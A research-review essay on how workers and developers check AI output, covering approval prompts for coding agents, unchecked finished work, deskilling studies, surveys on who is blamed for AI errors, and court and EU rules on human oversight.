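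Claude Code users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presented for approval. One reason may be that, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds, most prompts show a bare command on a single line, while a plan gives the user much more information. Plans also take less time to review in total, since spending twenty seconds on each of a hundred commands would take over half an hour. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

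Even a careful reader can learn little from some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 105 of them the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

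Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss an action such as deleting a customer's data, which may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one.

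Approval fatigue may also explain why people approve more. Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may instead reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

### Finished work gets fewer questions

People who use chatbots for other kinds of work also seem to pay more attention to giving directions than to checking results. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for eleven behaviours that it associates with skilled use. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something finished, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The differences between these and the other conversations, in percentage points, were:

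| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced finished work |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Asking for further changes | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Noticing missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic offers three explanations. Work that looks finished may not seem to need checking. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. Or people may check the work elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

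The last explanation could account for the whole difference in fact-checking. The classifier analyzes only what people write to Claude. An analyst who checks a vacancy rate against the source table and finds it correct has no reason to mention it, and if it's wrong, she may correct it in her own copy. People are more likely to use reports than explanations outside the conversation, so the record probably misses more checking of reports. The first explanation fits earlier research in which people treated fluent text as accurate, but these conversations don't establish it.

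The study also leaves out conversations without several exchanges, so it doesn't cover people who took the first answer and left. Within the sample, people who asked for changes were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't. Anthropic sensibly recommends treating a first answer as a starting point, but the comparison can't show that asking for changes makes anyone more critical, because a longer conversation also gives people more opportunities to question its reasoning.

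Some users may not check an answer because it gives them no source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and users' responses to them, from two collections of real conversations. Of these answers, 31.9% attributed a claim to a source, but only 1.33% included a web address. Most features of an answer that were associated with more checking were also associated with more outright challenges. Only expressions of uncertainty were linked slightly more to checking than to challenges. This gives some support to the idea that an AI should admit doubt, though chatbots may also express doubt on questions that people would have checked anyway.

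### Longer tasks and several agents at once

The amount of work to check is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the study of OpenAI's Codex, used a model to estimate how long users' requests would have taken an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

Part of that increase may come from people making more requests. If 1% of all requests are that large and users go from making ten requests a month to thirty, the share of users who make at least one that large would rise from about 10% to 26%, even if the typical request stayed the same. The estimates come from a small sample of people who had let OpenAI use their data for training, so the results may not hold for other users.

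Some people also supervise several agents at once. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two at once in the week studied, but 29% of OpenAI's own staff ran five or more at some point. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI each had agents working for a combined 71 hours or more in an average day. A person who spent eight hours checking that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. Tests and other software can do some of the checking, and an hour of running time may produce only a short result. But these users still have to choose which work to look at, and the records don't show how they choose.

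How much people delegate also depends on which product they use. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report compares blog posts and articles written in Claude's chat products with those written in Claude Code. The median chat had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had one user prompt. People who write articles in a coding tool are unusual, and they may have prepared detailed instructions. But Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code across all kinds of output when both products used the same family of models. Employers who want staff to follow a draft as it develops may therefore achieve more by choosing a different product than by telling staff to trust AI less.

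### What the logs leave out

Most of these studies come from companies that sell the systems they describe. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that every number in the Codex study comes from OpenAI. Two of that study's authors are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paid the two academics who worked on its later study of organisations. Payment doesn't make the results wrong, and the later study found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, a result that doesn't promote OpenAI's products. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't examine the conversations, so they have to rely on the company for both the choice of questions and the answers.

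The companies also tend to measure what their systems record automatically. OpenAI reports that in the firms that use its products most, each active user generates 8.3 times as much AI output as in a typical firm. This figure measures how much text and code the system produced, including any that users discarded.

When studies do measure success, a model usually rates it from the transcript. To test this, Baumann and colleagues had people rate 100 sessions, and 88 received at least 50 points out of 100. The model had rated 87.5% of all sessions that highly. The agreement is reassuring about the model's ratings, but an error that neither user nor agent noticed would probably escape both the people and the model, since they used the same transcripts. In the same collection, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' projects, so a session can evidently look successful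 while much of its output goes unused.

A transcript also leaves out work that people do themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a further analysis of these records, found that users had changed the project's files directly in 59% of sessions. Someone who read only the chat might think a developer had accepted the agent's code when the developer had in fact repaired it.

Baumann and colleagues could compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept because the logging software links each session to the saved code. A pension fund could do something similar by storing the AI's draft with the analyst's final report. Comparing the two would show every figure the analyst corrected and every forecast she deleted, and a year later the fund could check which forecasts were right.

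## What workers say about checking and blame

Usage records don't show the checking that people do outside their conversation with an AI system. Researchers can ask people about that checking, why they skipped a check, and who they expect to take the blame for an error, but people can't report errors they didn't notice.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They asked whether the workers had thought critically about each task, and whether this took more or less effort than it would have without AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers also described their effort shifting from producing material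 to checking it and combining it with the rest of their work.

The survey can't establish that AI makes people think less, although many readers interpreted it that way. Suppose the pension-fund analyst thinks hard about rent forecasts and hardly at all about routine emails, with or without AI. She is also confident that AI can write the emails but doubts that it can forecast rents. Her answers would link high confidence in AI with little thinking, even though AI hadn't changed how she thinks. If she is right about what the system does well, the same answers would describe calibrated reliance. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between tasks that they have measured.

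The question about effort has a different weakness, because it asks people to compare the effort they spent with AI to the effort they would have spent without it. An analyst who has used AI for a year may not remember well how long she used to spend on a forecast. Less effort also doesn't always mean less thought, since a calculator saves effort on work that needs little judgement. And a fluent draft may make her feel she has thought the argument through when she has only followed it.

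Self-confidence may not protect people as well as the survey suggests. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A confident worker might report more critical thinking and still miss the same errors as a less confident one.

### Time saved and time passed on

Scientists also describe work moving from producing to checking. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

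A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, and with AI it comes up with sixteen and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by six a month instead of two, but it also tests more hypotheses. The laboratory loses out only if the extra hypotheses are so much worse that sorting through them uses up the time it saved, or if people start to treat untested ideas as results. The seven hours saved are the scientists' own estimate, in a study by a company that sells AI, and such estimates can easily leave out time that other people spend.

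People call AI-made work "workslop" when it looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with. In Lijo's example of two analysts, the one who skipped the check saved 28 minutes. If the recipient then spent two hours on the wrong figures, their employer would lose about an hour and a half, yet a survey of senders alone would record a saving.

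These figures are less solid than their precision suggests. Some of the researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, although they worked with academics at Stanford. The recipients judged for themselves whether a document was bad and whether AI had written it. Colleagues also sent each other poor work before 2022, so the cost of workslop is only the increase over what people used to spend on repairing such work. The extra reviewing that core developers did after Copilot's release is better evidence that work moves to reviewers, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

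Walther (2026) argues in *AI Workslop* that workslop is only the visible symptom of a larger problem. In the simple model of checking, a sender who bears little of the loss has little reason to check, which is one reason to agree. Managers may end up with much of the extra work. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, describes research by the Conference Board, a business research group, which surveyed 775 leaders and conducted 20 interviews. The research found that leaders have to review more AI-generated work while maintaining quality and developing their staff.

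### Making a draft safe to send

Interviews can show what people mean when they say they check. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people, including lawyers, designers, shopkeepers and financial consultants, at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Participants said that making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which the researchers call release work, was usually harder than producing the draft. One financial consultant said that AI cut tasks from two hours to thirty or forty minutes.

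At one law firm, a partner told the team to treat AI output only as a starting point, and a librarian checked with the government's printers and official gazette whether Parliament had changed the law. A sales manager at an import business often found that an AI's answer was convincing but its links were dead, and had to look for other sources to defend the answer. Some people also kept certain decisions for themselves. The head of research at a printing company let AI analyse financial data but would "never allow it to make financial decisions" alone.

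Participants checked the work because a client might challenge it, more than because they distrusted AI in general, which fits the model of checking. Twelve of the 27 participants owned or had founded their business, and most dealt directly with clients, so they would bear much of the loss from a mistake. A small business may therefore check more carefully than a large one with a longer AI policy, but the interviews included no large firms.

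A draft can be easier to defend without being more accurate. Someone who looks for sources to support an answer they already believe will tend to find them, even if the answer is wrong. The sales manager would learn more by looking up the figure without the AI's answer in mind and then comparing the two.

Comparing several AI systems has a similar weakness. The financial consultant gave three systems the same prompt and checked their answers against each other. If each system were wrong on one question in ten and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand. If they had all learned the same mistake from the same sources, they could all be wrong on one in ten, and the consultant would learn nothing from their agreement. Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), published by Glean, which sells workplace AI, reports that 60% of American workers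 rerun prompts through several tools because the first output wasn't good enough. Someone who reruns a prompt until an answer looks good may just be choosing the answer they like best.

AI seems most helpful in unfamiliar fields, where its work is also hardest to check. A partner in a supply business used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where they had little experience, and felt the contribution went far beyond those of many experienced people. A trainer in the power industry warned that outside your own field "you cannot review it, you cannot check". The interviews don't show whether the proposal was good, and the partner may not have been able to tell.

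Participants also had to fix fluent text that didn't suit the local context. The systems often produced text for Western readers and handled local languages and institutions badly. One consultant who presented a radio segment for entrepreneurs asked ChatGPT for topics, then looked for real cases from the Hausa-speaking community to illustrate them. Other editing had little to do with accuracy. A business adviser said they reworded drafts until it would be difficult or impossible to tell that AI had helped. That might protect the adviser's reputation, but it also removes a reason for readers to check the text closely.

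Abdulhamid and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, recruited only people who used AI at least three times a week, which excluded anyone who had stopped using it because checking took too long. They relied mainly on participants' accounts of their own habits. The tools were also primitive by today's standards. One participant avoided ChatGPT for current information because its knowledge ended in September 2021. Dead links may be less of a problem now, but clients can still ask where a claim came from.

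### From doing to supervising

Work has changed in the same way at larger companies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than twenty companies closely, and more than fifty organisations took part in interviews, meetings or events. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers spoke to executives introducing generative AI, managers overseeing it and employees using it between 2023 and 2025. Armstrong and Shah (2026) report in *Humans in the Loop* that workers increasingly supervise tasks instead of carrying them out. For example, some customer-service staff now oversee customers' conversations with a chatbot.

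Whether this makes a job better depends on what there is to supervise. Operators in nuclear power stations have interesting and well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range in offices, where some people will have the tedious task of reading through AI output and others will interpret it and work out what went wrong. They found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills employers need. Some companies used it so that less skilled people could do a task, while others needed at least as much expertise as before from the person checking its output.

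Armstrong and Shah also warn of moral hazard, which arises when people can take risks whose consequences fall on others. A worker can use AI to produce work that looks impressive but contains errors or hides their lack of understanding. Armstrong and Shah suggest holding workers accountable for what they produce with AI, testing them with planted errors, and rewarding vigilance. Yin and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy mathematically.

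Accountability helps only if the worker had the time and the means to do better. Armstrong and Shah recognise part of this problem, since they also advise employers to manage workload and design tools that help people understand what is happening. Their evidence comes from companies willing to discuss their experiments, and Google partly funded the research, so it may be of little use for understanding firms that handled AI badly.

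### What people say and what they do

In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was introducing an AI system for personnel questions alongside an older search tool. Employees typed in a question and received either an AI-written answer with links to company documents or, if the system had too little material, a list of search results. The system gives a rare chance to compare different kinds of answers.

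The researchers found that employees came to trust the answers by checking sources, comparing the two systems, and asking colleagues or the personnel department when in doubt. But in a survey of 25 employees, 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources. Both findings could be true if people open a source only when an answer looks doubtful, but they would then miss errors that look right. For example, an employee who is given the leave rules for the wrong country might book her holiday because the number of days seems reasonable, and nobody in the personnel department would hear about the mistake until it caused trouble. Nineteen of the 25 said they would rephrase their question after a poor answer, but they would first have to notice that it was poor.

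With only 25 respondents, the survey can't show how common this is. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share who seldom open sources could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Some interviewees had helped introduce or run the system, so they may have been unusually interested in its sources. Ali and colleagues also had search records, but from different countries than the survey, so they couldn't compare what employees said with what the same employees did.

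Most people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment said they usually check details themselves when they use AI, yet participants often accepted faulty answers unchanged. Those who said they check may still have been telling the truth. Some may have checked and missed the error, and others may be more careful when choosing a flat for themselves than for a researcher.

How researchers phrase the question probably matters a great deal. In *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, Cawley (2026) reports that barely any workers verify information from AI, which seems to contradict what those participants said. But an analyst who checks two of the forty figures in a report can truthfully say both that she checks AI output and that she doesn't verify everything it tells her. It would be more useful to ask how many figures in her last AI draft she compared with a source, and which ones,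 because she is more likely to remember a recent draft than to describe her habits accurately.

### Whom people would blame

People disagree widely about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. Startups Magazine describes a survey in which the software company Asana asked workers who should be accountable when an AI agent fails.

| Who should be accountable | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| The person using the agent | 20% |
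| The IT team | 18% |
| Whoever created the agent | 9% |
| No one, or don't know | 39% |

The last row combines two different answers. Someone who says no one is responsible believes in something like Matthias's responsibility gap, while someone who doesn't know may only want more information. "Don't know" is a sensible answer to a question about agents in general, because blame depends on what happened. The user is probably mostly to blame if they ignored a warning, but much of the blame belongs to the IT team if it knew about a fault and told nobody.

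*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a study from the Wharton business school in which managers also said it was unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI more autonomy. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), a round-up of other research, lists the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board among those who might be blamed.

Fully autonomous agents are still largely hypothetical for most companies. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that in Wharton's annual survey of 1,416 American business leaders and employees, 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously. Where agents don't act autonomously, a person presumably still has some part in the decision, so the more pressing question is how much blame that person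 deserves for approving it.

In the same survey, 78% of leaders believed that employees received adequate training in AI, but only 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees agreed. This gap is one likely source of disagreement about blame. If an untrained employee misses an error, a leader who thinks the training was adequate will probably blame carelessness, while the employee will blame the lack of training. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that executives are twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. If the people who set deadlines trust AI more than the people who check its work do, they may allow too little time for checking and then be surprised by the errors.

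Uncertainty about who makes decisions can lead to uncertainty about blame, though the two are separate problems. In the Conference Board survey that Sugue describes, 37% of leaders said that ownership of leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear. At the pension fund, such a decision might be how long a manager gets to review a report. If nobody clearly owns that decision, an error will be hard to trace back to it, and the manager who signed the report will be the easiest person to blame.

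Salesforce and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,132 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand, and 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern about using AI autonomously, more than named any other. Over a third were already delegating specific tasks to agents. Salesforce and Asana both sell AI agents, and companies that worry about accountability may want to buy products that promise to manage it, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. But both companies would also have had a reason to play down such worries.

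The Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and reports that 28% blame their own mistakes on AI. It gives the example of Michael, a financial analyst who sends his finance chief an AI summary without opening the source file, then blames the tool when three figures turn out to be wrong. Michael could have opened the file and knew he hadn't, so he deserves a good part of the blame. But calling every such error the worker's "own mistake" assumes that the worker is responsible, when another analyst might have sent the same summary because her manager wanted it in five minutes.

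The managers in the "AI employee" experiment divided up accountability for particular documents, which people answering these surveys did not do. An employer could use a similar exercise before anything goes wrong. For example, the pension fund could describe the wrong lease date on page 41 to the manager, the director and the team that installed the system, and ask each separately who should have caught it. If each names one of the others, probably nobody is checking the leases.

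## Whether relying on AI weakens the ability to check it

A manager who reads leases for years learns where to look for the clause that lets a tenant leave early. If an AI system summarises the leases for him, he gets less of that practice and may become worse at noticing errors in the summaries. The worry is that reviewing work takes skill, people need practice to gain or keep that skill, and delegation takes the practice away. In the earlier model, relying on AI would over time lower d, the chance that a check finds an error. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators.

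Junior lawyers build skill through practice. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) describes a junior who drafts a memo, gets it back covered in a senior colleague's corrections, and revises it. In Cline's account, the mental work is in writing the memo rather than reading it. If AI writes the draft, the junior is left only with the reading.

Checking AI's work takes skill, but people who check it poorly may have that skill and not use it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* says the consultants who chose the wrong brand after following GPT-4 lacked the expertise to detect its errors. But most consultants randomly assigned to work without AI found the right brand, so roughly half of those who chose wrongly with GPT-4 would probably have chosen correctly alone.

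The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts stop practising and get worse, from never-skilling, in which novices never become good. An analyst who wrote reports for ten years before using AI risks deskilling, while a graduate who starts work this year risks never-skilling. Researchers can compare the analyst with her past self, but they have to compare the graduate with a similar graduate who learned without AI.

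### Experts who may lose a skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors who use AI get worse without it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared procedures done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

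A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the rate may vary with the season. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for other factors, though they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Neither experienced nor less experienced doctors showed a significant change in how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after they gave it up. The rate for less experienced doctors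 rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase.

Both studies may be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have got used to letting the software direct their attention, a habit that could fade once they stopped using it. That would be reassuring about their underlying skill but less so about their work, because most people who use AI at work keep using it, as the Polish doctors did.

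The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. Its margin of error includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could hide any harm from the AI.

### Beginners who may never acquire it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010). It also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to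 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most obviously needs. That comparison was exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that programmers without AI got more practice. They typically ran into three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

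| How programmers used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

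The last three groups averaged about 69%. The programmers without AI must have averaged roughly two thirds, so people who used AI in the better ways seem to have done about as well as those without it, but no better. The groups were very small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who already partly understood this kind of programming would find it easier to ask a good question about concepts, and would probably do better on the quiz anyway. Still, the worst result is worrying for anyone who plans to have AI do the checking too, because the four people in that group were using it to find and fix mistakes.

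Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after about a quarter of an hour with AI. In their second experiment, they gave people 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning and set three more. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others (p = 0.019). Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to multiply fractions, but the people without AI had practised more, and those with it may have come to expect instant answers and stopped trying, especially as they earned nothing for correct answers.

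People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Self-selection could explain some of the poor results among those who asked for answers. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had access. Neither group had help from AI, so this gap probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use an AI when offered one.

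A school experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which kind of help students got. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in mathematics classes at Turkish high schools. One version gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to Liu, Christian and colleagues, students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and the version that gave hints prevented part of this harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) estimate the benefit of withholding answers at 0.18 standard deviations, which means the average student with hints would score higher than about 57% of students without them.

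Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over a career, and longer studies usually can't establish cause. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which knowledge workers who often used AI were worse at critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also turn to AI more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among programmers linked to elite contests, but some may have turned to AI because they had stopped improving. HR Dive (2026) reports a survey in which half of employees called themselves too dependent on AI at work, though this is evidence of a common worry rather than of actual overdependence.

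Usage records don't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they capture people using skills they already have far more readily than they capture newcomers learning those skills. In the logs, a graduate who gets good reports from an AI system may look much like an expert.

### People who learned from AI

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later the difference was 3.9 points (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first gap, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, but nobody broke them in the second session.

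Students who had AI do the writing handed in much better essays on the first day. A week later, when they had to write alone, the advantage was gone. This matches the pattern among the programmers, but the result comes from perhaps six or seven students.

Students generally learned more with AI, while programmers learned less. Both experiments used GPT-4o, so the model can't explain the difference, but incentives might. The students could win money for correct test answers, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it but spent more of that time reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid the programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. Most offices are closer to the programmers' arrangement, since an analyst who finishes a report early is usually given another report rather than time to study the leases.

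Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), which is better than the warnings suggest. But many of the systems in this research had restrictions or instructions that made them better tutors, and an assistant that a company buys to save time may have none.

Some evidence suggests that people learn on the job while using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. During outages, agents who had used the AI for a few months still handled chats faster than before they had it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the most speed, the opposite of what we would expect if they had become dependent on it. But outages were rare, and speed during one doesn't show whether the agents could spot a bad suggestion.

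A trial with patent lawyers comes closer to the work of the pension-fund analyst. According to The Signal, an AI newsletter, Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months. On a final test without AI, these lawyers outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations. The advantage was clear among senior lawyers, while juniors who had been given access had more good results and more poor ones. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI came with training in how to use it, which may explain part of the advantage. The difference between seniors and juniors is consistent with people needing a foundation before they can learn from an AI's drafts, though three months is a short time in a legal career.

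Some of what looks like learning from AI may only be a better starting point for the next task. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment with about 100 law students, in which those who had used AI to synthesise source material did better on a later analysis without it. They may have reasoned better or just had better material to reason from. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues (2026) also found that some gains survived when people lost access to AI, but they avoid calling this learning because the follow-up came immediately and concerned the same task. Similarly, an analyst could understand one building better after using AI but be no better at checking a report on the next.

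### Which skills a reviewer can afford to lose

Shen and Tamkin consider three skills important for overseeing an AI that writes code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the principles behind it. They consider remembering the exact form of a command less important. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, knowledge of the subject also seemed to matter more than being a programmer.

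One way to extend this to other work is to ask whether a mistake would be obvious. If an AI gets a command wrong, the program usually stops, so a programmer can safely forget the command. But if it counts offices under renovation as vacant, the report still looks normal. The analyst can therefore let her skill at writing spreadsheet formulas and opening paragraphs fade, but she has to remember what counts as vacant and roughly what vacancy rate to expect in each city.

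People may learn to check work by doing the tasks that AI can now do for them. The programmers without AI probably got better at finding errors because they had to fix their own faulty code. An experienced analyst can perhaps stop writing first drafts without much harm, but a graduate who never writes one may not learn which figures are easy to get wrong. Explanations from an AI may replace only part of that experience.

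Practice also costs money. Suppose the analyst writes one report in ten without AI, which costs the fund $300 in extra time, and that this keeps d at 0.8 when it would otherwise fall to 0.6. If a tenth of AI drafts contain an error, she catches on average 0.18 more errors in the other nine reports. The practice pays for itself if a missed error costs more than about $1,700, so it would be worthwhile for a wrong lease date on the fund's largest building but not for the $500 error in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured how much practice a reviewer needs to stay good at catching errors. The fund has a further reason to hesitate before paying for a graduate's practice, because the graduate may take the skill to another employer.

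## Rules and documented failures

An analyst who signs an AI's draft is responsible for it, even if she has lost the skill to check it. If she works at a pension fund, her employer decides the consequences of a mistake, usually in private. When a lawyer signs a filing that contains an AI's mistake, a court rules on it and publishes its reasons, so much of the detailed evidence on how people divide the blame for AI errors comes from court cases.

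### Who has to answer

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a document filed in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious case for changing it, as far as they know after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule doesn't mention AI, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explained how it applies to lawyers who file AI output in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a made-up citation was real can still break the rule. Lawyers can leave the research to a colleague or a machine, but they can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing.

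Courts disagree about how much fault a sanction requires. When a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side, the federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith, while the Kansas court asked only whether the lawyers had acted reasonably.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is guidance and not law, managers also have to set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors have to make sure that staff get training and follow the professional rules. The opinion sets no minimum amount of checking. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the amount depends on the tool and the task.

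Some states have written new rules because of AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's decision *In re Amendments* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, changed what people promise when they sign a court filing. Since 15 June 2026, every signer, with or without a lawyer, has promised that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already promised that there were good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their knowledge. The new promise has no such qualification, so on its wording an honest mistake could break it. It covers only legal authorities, so if an AI invented a witness, a court would have to rely on the older promise.

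Florida's court adopted the rule to replace differing local orders, many of which required people to disclose AI use, and told lower courts to stop requiring disclosure. Its approach resembles Ye's proposal to ask who can answer for a judgement rather than whether AI helped. Other states address AI users directly. According to NY Daily Record (2026), New York requires people who use AI for court papers to understand what it can and can't do and to make sure the papers are accurate. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations.

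The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The human authors are responsible for all of it, including any passages a chatbot wrote.

Most of these rules put the duty on a named person. This makes it easy to identify who is responsible for an error, but largely leaves that person to find the time and means to check.

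Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

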